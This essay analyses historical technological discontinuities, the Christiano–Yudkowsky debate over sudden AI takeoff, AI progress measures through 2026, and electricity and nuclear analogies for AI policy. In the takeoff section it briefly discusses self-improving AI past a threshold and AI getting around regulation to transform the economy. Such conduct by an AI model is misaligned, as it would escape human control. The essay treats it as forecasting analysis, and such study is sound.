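| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
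| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
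| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events caused moderate robust discontinuities. Another 48 departed from the expected trend by at least ten years, but these departures may mean little because the earlier data were too noisy, short or irregular.

Whether a technology appears to have improved in a sudden jump depends a good deal on the measure chosen. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge jump in speed for a message of 140 characters, but a ship would still have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

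About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust discontinuity, but people had suggested these trends because they looked abrupt. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Many of the trends cover centuries, and the average chance of such a jump in any one year was only about 0.1%. Grace warns that much of the data seems unreliable and that the method involves many judgements. For example, two obscure cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 appear to be over a thousand years ahead of the trend, quite possibly because the researchers knew so little about earlier gins. Even so, she would be surprised if better work added or removed more than three of the ten discontinuities.

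Some famous inventions did not produce large jumps. Penicillin, for example, caused no discontinuity of ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Jumps were much more common in features that are good to have but aren't the main purpose of the product, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The altitude of the Paris Gun's shells is another such feature, since the Germans wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away and the altitude was a by-product.

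### How aeroplanes overtook the liners

The Wright Flyer isn't among the ten. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which the record-holding ocean liner averaged across the Atlantic by 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer could have crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its longest flight covered less than a fifth of a mile, so it had no effect on the Atlantic record.

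Aeroplanes became faster and could fly farther between 1903 and 1919, but ships kept the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing because no aeroplane could get across. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' best speed. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The speed of aeroplanes themselves rose more steadily. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years' progress, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend.

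The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped because a vehicle's speed counted only if it had the range to cross. A missile's unpowered warhead needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to coast that far, while the fastest suitable aircraft in AI Impacts' series flew at 288 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who followed rockets and aeroplanes separately could have predicted this.

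AI could produce jumps of the same kind. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and an AI system fails the job if it gets any step wrong. With a 95% chance of success at each step, it finishes the job 0.6% of the time. At 99% that rises to 37%, and at 99.9% to 90%. An employer who looks only at finished jobs would see a useless system become useful quite suddenly, while anyone measuring the steps would see steady improvement. So the history of flight is a reason to expect surprises in what AI is good for, but fewer for people who measure the right things.

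### A bomb that didn't need to be efficient

Over about a thousand years before 1945, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power. The plutonium bomb of 1945 weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, making it about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. This jump did not come from earlier improvements that had gone unnoticed until explosives met some threshold of range or reliability. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons of atoms, whereas a nuclear bomb splits the nucleus, which releases millions of times as much energy per atom.

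A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* adds that the theory behind the atomic bomb came before the bomb itself. Thomas Savery built a steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out how efficient such an engine could be, so the early engines were crude. The bomb's designers could calculate what they were aiming for, but the commenter overstates the case in concluding that the first bombs were close to the physical optimum. Only about a sixth of the plutonium in the 1945 bomb split, and by the early 1960s the United States had a bomb of about the same weight and more than a thousand times the power. The first bomb beat every chemical explosive despite its inefficiency because fission releases far more energy per kilogram than chemical reactions do.

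The scarcity of uranium and plutonium also made the bomb look more sudden. Engineers usually build weak versions of a new device and improve them, but there was too little material for that. According to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, making enough of it was part of the technical progress. This work took place in secret factories and doesn't show up in a chart of explosive power. Nuclear weapons also didn't clearly deliver more explosive power for the money at first, though AI Impacts considers the evidence on cost weak.

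AI would improve as suddenly as explosives did only if someone found a method that differed from present ones as much as fission differs from burning, and that outperformed them even in a crude first version. Quantum computers use a different physical principle from ordinary computers, but their first versions performed worse at nearly everything.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

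In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships instead. The *Great Eastern* came about 400 years ahead of the trend, whether ship size is assumed to grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year.

But the warships had been growing faster than that, along something closer to a hyperbola:

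*y* = *C*/(*T* − *t*),

where *C* is a constant and *T* is a year in which the curve becomes infinitely high. For the warships, *T* was around the end of the 1860s. On this curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on how one measures its size. It could hardly have been earlier. A ship *k* times as big as the curve predicts is early by (1 − 1/*k*)(*T* − *t*) years, which is always less than the time remaining before *T*, however enormous the ship.

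The hyperbola fitted past ship sizes better, but it predicted an infinitely large ship around 1870. On many measures, nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere goes by length and gets a different figure, 41 years. No other ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s 211 metres until 1899. His figure measures how long others took to catch up, so it partly reflects how little shipowners wanted another such ship after the first had lost money for years.

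Sempere found the same problem in records for travelling round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year early if travel time had been falling in a straight line, and 27.5 years early if it had been falling by a steady percentage. (The straight line would eventually have predicted journeys that took less than no time.)

The size of the jump made by the Atlantic flight also depends on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. Liners went from about 8 knots in 1838 to about 26 in 1909. Alcock and Brown were about 300 years early if speeds were rising by a quarter of a knot each year, but only about 75 years early if they were growing by 1.7% a year, which AI Impacts would call moderate. The bomb is a safer example of a sudden jump. Using the rounded figures above, it came more than 5,000 years early assuming steady percentage growth, and about three million years early assuming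 a straight line.

### Christiano, Shah and Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued online for days about whether such cases are evidence about AI. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, later joined in, mostly on Christiano's side.

Christiano thinks inventions usually start as poor prototypes. A small team can make a sudden advance while the stakes are low, but the Wrights' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then many people were working on aircraft. He argues that once an industry is large, its researchers have already found the easy improvements, and progress comes from many small ones. He thought AI had reached that stage and would develop like computers, cars and solar panels. He considers a jump as sudden as nuclear weapons to be the limit of what is plausible.

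Yudkowsky replied that one could cite the Wright Flyer as easily as the bomb. He denies that a machine with 95% of the necessary technology must have a large fraction of the effect. He points out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but haven't got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies try to make useful machines at every stage. That is a good reason to expect useful machines before human-level ones, but it doesn't show how long before. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so that growth looks ordinary until an AI can get around them.

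His other example is the threshold at which a reactor's chain reaction starts to grow, and he expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold. Suppose each improvement makes possible further improvements worth a fraction *f* of its own value. The total is then 1 + *f* + *f*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *f*) times the first improvement. This is 2 times the first improvement when *f* is 0.5, 10 times when it is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. When *f* reaches 1, the total has no limit.

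Fermi's team anticipated the threshold because they took measurements as the reactor grew. Researchers could do the same for AI if *f* rose from 0.5 to 1 over ten years, but not if one new design raised it that far in a month. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how fast *f* would change, and we can't infer that from the history of ships and explosives.

Shah starts from a chance of about 5%, as though one technology in twenty had made the relevant kind of jump. He would raise it if AI involved something like entirely new physics, but he sees no sign of that. Sempere objected that 5% was too low. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* he had looked at 50 technologies he considered roughly random, and found big discontinuities in between 4 and 12 of them, or 8% to 24%.

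Sempere codes aviation, one of the 12, as a big discontinuity because the Wrights were "more analytical and capable than any before them". Shah agreed that people went from not flying to flying, but considered this irrelevant to AI, since the Flyer had little effect on anything people cared about and few people had been working on flight. AI Impacts' airspeed series can't show whether the Wrights broke an earlier trend because it starts with them. Sempere's ratings are quick judgements from reading about each technology, without the measurements that AI Impacts collected.

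Shah was willing to accept a 24% chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he pointed out that the dispute is about a jump at one particular point, around human-level AI. If a field has a 24% chance of a jump over ten equally risky periods, the chance in any one of them is under 3%. This is a fair correction to Sempere's number, but it assumes the periods are equally risky. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is concentrated around human level, because that is roughly where AI could take over the work of improving itself.

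*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) uses Grace's study to argue that large jumps are rare in fields where people are trying hard to improve the measure in question. It adds that after a breakthrough in one part of a problem, the other parts often still hold up the whole. The second point seems sound, but the first needs qualifying. Liner companies competed for decades for the Blue Riband, the title of the fastest ship on the Atlantic. Their effort made a jump by a ship unlikely, but it didn't prevent the jump of 1919 by other means. Heavy spending on language models may similarly rule out easy leaps by language models, but it is much weaker evidence against a leap by a different method that few people are watching.

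### AI's measured progress to 2026

AI Impacts studied two AI trends and found no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress in either. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of earlier results, and the contest had begun only in 2010.

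Go is the best candidate for a jump. The figures come from Christiano, who did not want to find one. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and he put AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program, about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier rate, that is 16 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 11 years. After adjusting for AlphaZero's extra computing power and for ratings that were probably inflated, he settled on about 10 years, at the edge of what AI Impacts calls moderate. He also noted that very little effort had gone into Go before.

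Broader measures show AI progress speeding up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 167 on Epoch's September 2026 page. That 41-point rise equals about five years of progress at the old pace, so no single model in that period can have been ten years ahead of the old pace.

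METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The length has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the recent values by up to 20%. The rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was about six and a half doublings, which would take three and a half years at the slower pace, so again no single step came near a ten-year discontinuity.

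This faster growth without a jump is unusual among the trends in Grace's study. Fifteen of her trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes came with a discontinuity. For example, the superconductor of 1987 came 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and afterwards the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check. AI may be an exception, or its acceleration may have been too mild to count as a sharp change.

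When something grows this fast, a jump must also be very large to equal many years of earlier progress. With a doubling every 196 days, a ten-year discontinuity would take more than 18 extra doublings. A model would have to go from tasks of about five hours to tasks of about two million hours, or a thousand years of one person's work. If a company released a model that could handle tasks a hundred times as long as today's best can, hardly anyone would call it gradual progress, but it would count as less than four years of progress under AI Impacts' method.

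METR might not be able to measure such a leap. It reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours.

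## Electricity, nuclear weapons and the size of the impact

However fast AI improves, its effect on the economy and on war depends on how people use it, which test scores don't measure. People estimating this effect often start by comparing AI to electricity or nuclear weapons. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, popularised the line "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that a Google search for the exact phrase in January 2020 returned about 37,000 results. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies.

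Predictions about the size of AI's impact depend largely on which precedent people start from. Electricity took about forty years to become the main source of power in American factories, so people who start from it expect AI to change nearly everything, slowly. People who start from the atomic bomb expect a sudden shift in the balance of power and want governments to prepare before it comes. Neither precedent covers a machine that can do research, which could include designing a better version of itself.

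### Forty years from the power station to the factory floor

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The remark became famous because productivity growth was so weak. In the United States, total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

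Some economists thought the statistics were missing the gains, and others thought that computers had been oversold. The economic historian Paul David had a third explanation. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argued that the early decades of electric power had looked much the same. The figures for American factories, which come from Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, show how long the change took:

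| Year | Steam engines' share of the power driving machinery | Electric motors' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | under 1% |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% |
| 1909 | 65% | 25% |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% |

Thomas Edison's first central power stations had opened at the start of the 1880s.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines and, through holes in the ceiling, up to the next floor. The shafts turned from morning until night even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows under the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

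The first factories to use electric power kept nearly all of this. Their owners replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors connected to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

Such a change could not save much, because power was a small part of a manufacturer's costs. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product. Devine puts the whole cost of driving the machinery, including the engine and its upkeep, at probably closer to 5% than 10%. An owner who halved a 5% share would have cut total costs by 2.5%.

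In the 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then shut down one department without stopping the others. The last step was unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

Unit drive looked extravagant because it often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as a shared shaft. Each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's hardest work, while machines on a shared shaft rarely all needed full power at once. Unit drive still saved energy at the US Government Printing Office, where 13 presses on a shared shaft used 0.553 watt-hours per impression, compared with 0.485 for presses with their own motors. When only five of the 13 were running, the shared shaft used more than 0.83 watt-hours per impression.

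The Printing Office gained far more from a 15% rise in output, because it could fit forty more presses into the same building. Other manufacturers arranged their machines in the order of the work and moved heavy parts with overhead cranes, which the shafts would have blocked. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

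Manufacturers often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. If labour and capital make up half the cost of a product, getting 25% more output from them cuts its total cost by 10%, four times the saving from halving the cost of power. The reports deserve some suspicion because they come from engineers' meetings where some speakers were selling motors. Francis Crocker, the Columbia professor who gave the figure of 20% to 30%, had co-founded a company that made motors.

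National statistics support the same conclusion, though. Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output rose by 64% while total working hours fell by 5%. Output per unit of capital, which had halved over the previous forty years, rose by 50%.

Electric motors were only one reason factories became more productive. Companies were also learning to coordinate their operations, and in about five years Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Immigration had fallen sharply since 1914, and scarce labour gave owners another reason to reorganise their factories.

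### Computers in 1990 and motors in 1900

David answered Solow that computers had reached roughly the stage that factory motors had reached around 1900. According to History News Network's retelling of his paper, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. David (2000) returned to the comparison with more data in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Computers provided 0.56% of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990.

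He also pointed out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. A simple model shows why. Suppose the new method costs a fraction *c* less than the old one, and a share *D* of production uses it, so that the average cost is 1 − *cD*. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, *D* grows at a rate proportional to *D*(1 − *D*), and productivity grows at a rate proportional to

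*cD*(1 − *D*)/(1 − *cD*).

Productivity grows fastest when the adoption share *D* equals (1 − √(1 − *c*))/*c*, where *c* is the fraction the new method saves. For a method that saves 25%, this is about 54% adoption. At 5% adoption, productivity grows at about a sixth of the peak rate.

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had, so the old timetable didn't apply. David replied that a faster processor doesn't speed up the work in proportion, partly because software grows to use the extra power. He thought the pace depended mainly on how hard it was to change everything around the machine. He also noticed that factory motors and computers had spread at almost exactly the same rate, about 26% a year, over comparable periods. However, the last five years of his computer series were an extrapolation, and he warned that such matches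 are usually coincidences.

Daniel Sichel had a simpler answer to Solow. He thought computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. An input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. Around 1990, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of income and grew by 17% a year, and software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Together they added about 0.26 percentage points to annual growth. This explains why computers hadn't produced a boom, without relying on an argument about factory layouts. But as David said, it doesn't explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

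American productivity did pick up afterwards. Output per hour in business grew by about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades, and then slowed again. David had been right that 1990 was too early to give up on computers. He could not have predicted from the history of the dynamo that the improvement would last only about ten years, and he didn't claim to. He wrote that the speed and effects of the change depended on decisions people had not yet made.

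Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely between countries. Electricity's share of factory power in Germany rose from 20% in 1907 to 76% in 1933, much as it did in America, yet German factories remained less productive than American ones. A later study that measured electrification by patents did find a general boost, so the question is still open. Forecasts that base AI's timetable on American factories rely on the country that seems to have gained the most from electricity.

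### What electricity did to war

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many different uses across most of the economy, and becomes far more valuable once people invent or change other things to go with it. A screw doesn't qualify because nearly every industry uses it for the same purpose. Ding and Dafoe also exclude aircraft engines, and point out that people speak of the "electrification" and "computerization" of armed forces but have no such word for aeroplanes.

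"Engines of Power", by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, uses electricity to predict how AI will affect military power. The paper expects the effects to arrive late and to be spread over many small uses. Much of the benefit would come indirectly, from factories that can produce more weapons. Armed forces would depend on civilian industry for engineers and equipment, so a country with a strong AI industry would gain more than one that only bought or copied a few systems. This contradicts the common view that AI will quickly let weaker powers catch up.

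The history of electric weapons shows how wrong forecasters can be. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. In 1911 *Technical World* magazine predicted wars in 1950 in which waves of electricity would sweep over hundreds of miles. Armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better aiming. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

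Radio took decades to spread through militaries. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio by 1900, but the German air force was not fully equipped with it until 1938. Submarines, which Ding and Dafoe use as a contrast because they had few other uses, spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them by 1913.

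Russia's experience fits the claim about industry. Its forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904, one of the first uses of electronic warfare, but Russia produced too little electrical equipment to build on that lead. Its electricity output per person reached Britain's 1910 level only around 1930.

The length of the delay depends heavily on what you count. Ding and Dafoe trace the electric firing of guns from British warships in the 1870s to the US Army's electrically driven miniguns in Vietnam, almost a century later. But the minigun was a different weapon for a different kind of war, and an army without one in 1914 wasn't failing to electrify. There is better evidence that the effects are broad and hard to foresee than there is for any specific length of delay.

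### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, made the best-known version of the argument from electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will keep control over how AI spreads, and that the large economic effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

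They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and finally organisations change how they work. Fast progress at the first stage doesn't guarantee fast progress at the last. One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In an independent test it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly flagging infections that doctors had already spotted. Such flaws give hospitals good reason to adopt these tools slowly.

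Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust user counts. In a survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that workers adopt chatbots without waiting for their employers or regulators, and that AI may soon speed up its own development.

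Their first point is clearly right about access. Electric power needed generating stations, cables and motors, and some old mills were still running on line shafts in the 1960s because the equipment lasted so long. People use chatbots over an existing network, on computers or phones they already own. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its release.

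Factories were slow to benefit from electricity mainly because owners who already had it took decades to redesign their buildings around it. The cables were a smaller cause. An office that uses a chatbot to write the same reports for the same committees is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines.

### The figures for 2026

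*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, measured by the same Census Bureau question. That is a rate of 6 percentage points a year, while electricity's share of factory power never rose by as much as 3 points a year over any decade in the table above. The comparison makes AI's spread look faster relative to electricity's, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI for a single task, while the factory figures measure electricity's share of the power used.

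Profits suggest that most firms haven't got far with the redesign. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Software development ought to be the easiest case, since programmers adopted AI early and their product needs no factory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to the September 2026 MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. As in David's account of electrification, the gains depend on other work too, because somebody still has to decide what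 to build, test it and find people who want it.

AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and *The Business Times* put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Customers don't usually spend that much on something useless, though they may be paying in the hope that it will be useful.

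Sichel's arithmetic helps reconcile the fast revenue with the flat profits. The two companies' combined revenue of a little over $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output. An input of that size that doubles in a year adds roughly 0.1 percentage points to growth, which would be hard to see in any statistics. After three more yearly doublings it would add about 0.8 points, which would be easy to notice. The figures for 2026 therefore fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present quite well, but they can't settle the dispute about the next ten years, which depends on whether the doubling continues.

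### A machine that does research

The second reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is more serious, because no earlier general-purpose technology could invent its own successor. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers about the pace of AI development. Some of the paper's extrapolations, which the researchers call tentative, suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

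How much that would speed things up depends on the parts of research that AI doesn't do. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast:

| Share of research time that AI removes | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

The first row uses a figure from Anthropic, which said in September that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, and people still supervise the work, so the real gain is probably smaller than 1.35 times. But the gains rise steeply in the lower rows of the table, so a laboratory that went from 80% to 95% would gain far more than one that went from nothing to 50%.

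The remaining 5% could be difficult. Experiments need time on expensive chips, and a faster researcher doesn't make them finish sooner. Good judgement may also be harder to automate than hard work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they show a gap between doing the steps of research and producing something that an expert accepts.

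Even very fast research would mainly speed up the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages. Hospitals would get better sepsis programs sooner, but would take as long as before to decide whether to trust them. This argument fails if AI can also do the reorganising, for instance by running new companies that compete with the old ones and have no established practices to change. The history of electric factories gives that worry some support, since many early electrified plants were new buildings designed around the motors. Nobody has yet shown that AI can run a substantial company by itself, so for now this is a reason to watch new firms more closely than old ones.

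### Forty-three studies of the nuclear comparison

Slow adoption would be little reassurance if a single AI system could decide a war, so people who worry about military power tend to compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. These works cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival states, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

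These works justify the comparison in similar ways. AI and nuclear technology both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could cause harm on a global scale. The works also largely agree on the differences. AI is mostly software, which inspectors can't weigh or detect with a Geiger counter. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than treaties do, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments that the danger is real.

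Some of the lessons come from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons succeeded later, once the two superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord draws another warning from the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. He argues that developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build powerful AI and hope secrecy will give them time to finish it.

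Hatz argues that critics of the comparison have missed most of its value. It provides concepts such as deterrence, shows what to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires AI to resemble a bomb very closely. That seems right, but all three are ways of suggesting ideas, and none is evidence that a proposal would work. The method of the review also favours its conclusion. It left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth or making a recommendation, so it mostly collected people who had already found nuclear history useful. (It does cite several of the comparison's critics elsewhere.)

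### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues go further and base a strategy on nuclear history. They accept that AI resembles electricity in its range of uses, but object that such comparisons "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI". This is a circular argument for choosing one comparison over another, because it assumes that AI has those implications, which is the point in dispute.

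People who compare AI to nuclear weapons also have reasons for concern that don't rely on the comparison. An AI far better than people at nearly everything could speed up all military research at once, and a state that had it alone might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Less capable systems could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids. Whether these claims are true depends on what AI systems will be able to do, and the comparison with the bomb only makes them easier to imagine.

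Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", any state that tried to get a decisive lead in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. They also propose that governments track advanced chips, much as they track uranium, to keep them away from terrorists.

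Mutual assured destruction stopped states from using weapons they already had, and it worked because some of those weapons would survive a first attack. Sabotage is supposed to stop a state from finishing a project, so the closer nuclear precedent is an attack on another country's bomb programme. That precedent is much less encouraging. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Nobody attacked the Soviet programme either, although Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had suggested preventive war.

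A saboteur also has to know when to act. China's bomb test was unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project might look from outside like any other busy data centre. If, to use invented numbers, a state had a 30% chance of noticing the decisive project in time and a 70% chance of stopping it once noticed, it would stop the project about one time in five. Better intelligence could improve those odds, so the strategy depends on watching data centres at least as much as on being able to damage them.

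### Getting the comparison right enough to use

A government that follows the electricity comparison would put most of its effort into education, research and helping ordinary firms adopt AI, and would expect to correct mistakes as they appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach and emphasize making society resilient to accidents and attacks instead of restricting who can have the technology.

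This policy relies on harm spreading as slowly as benefit, and there is no reason why it must. A country gains little when one factory moves its machines, because national productivity is an average over thousands of factories. A cyberattack needs only one capable attacker, who can act without a committee's approval or a converted building. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders will use AI too, such as by finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers do. That may hold for software, which a company can repair in days, but it is harder to believe for a hospital's old equipment or for defences against a new disease.

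A government that follows the nuclear comparison would count chips, restrict exports and negotiate with its rivals. This can work only if dangerous AI requires something scarce that outsiders can detect. Chips partly qualify, since very few companies make the most advanced ones. But they aren't radioactive, so they are harder to find than uranium. A trained model is also a file, so someone who steals a copy doesn't need the chips used to train it. According to Hatz's review, Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, acknowledge both problems.

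The amount of computing a dangerous AI project needs can also change. Physics sets a lower limit on the plutonium in a bomb, which decades of clever design haven't got around, but no such limit is known for AI. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a group can reach that ability with about a thousandth of the chips, and an inspector who looks only for the largest data centres will miss that group.

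## Why people make these comparisons and how well they forecast

People who compare AI to electricity or the atomic bomb usually want their audience to do something, such as train engineers or restrict the sale of chips. Companies that compare quantum computers to the first aeroplanes often want investment. These motives help to explain why such comparisons are common, but they don't make the comparisons wrong. Researchers have tested separately whether comparisons change people's minds and whether they lead to accurate forecasts.

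### Promises that come before products

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how predictions affect what people do before the outcome is known. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar in the field, who wrote that technological promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". For example, someone promises that a machine is possible, a funder pays for the work, and rival laboratories join in because they don't want to be left behind. The extra money and people make success somewhat more likely, so a promise can help bring about what it predicts, as long as the machine is physically possible.

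A technology depends most on promises when it is new, because it has no sales yet. An investor who hears that a quantum computer constantly makes errors and has no commercial use has little reason to buy shares. If the investor also hears that the aeroplane was once just as useless, those problems look normal for an early stage.

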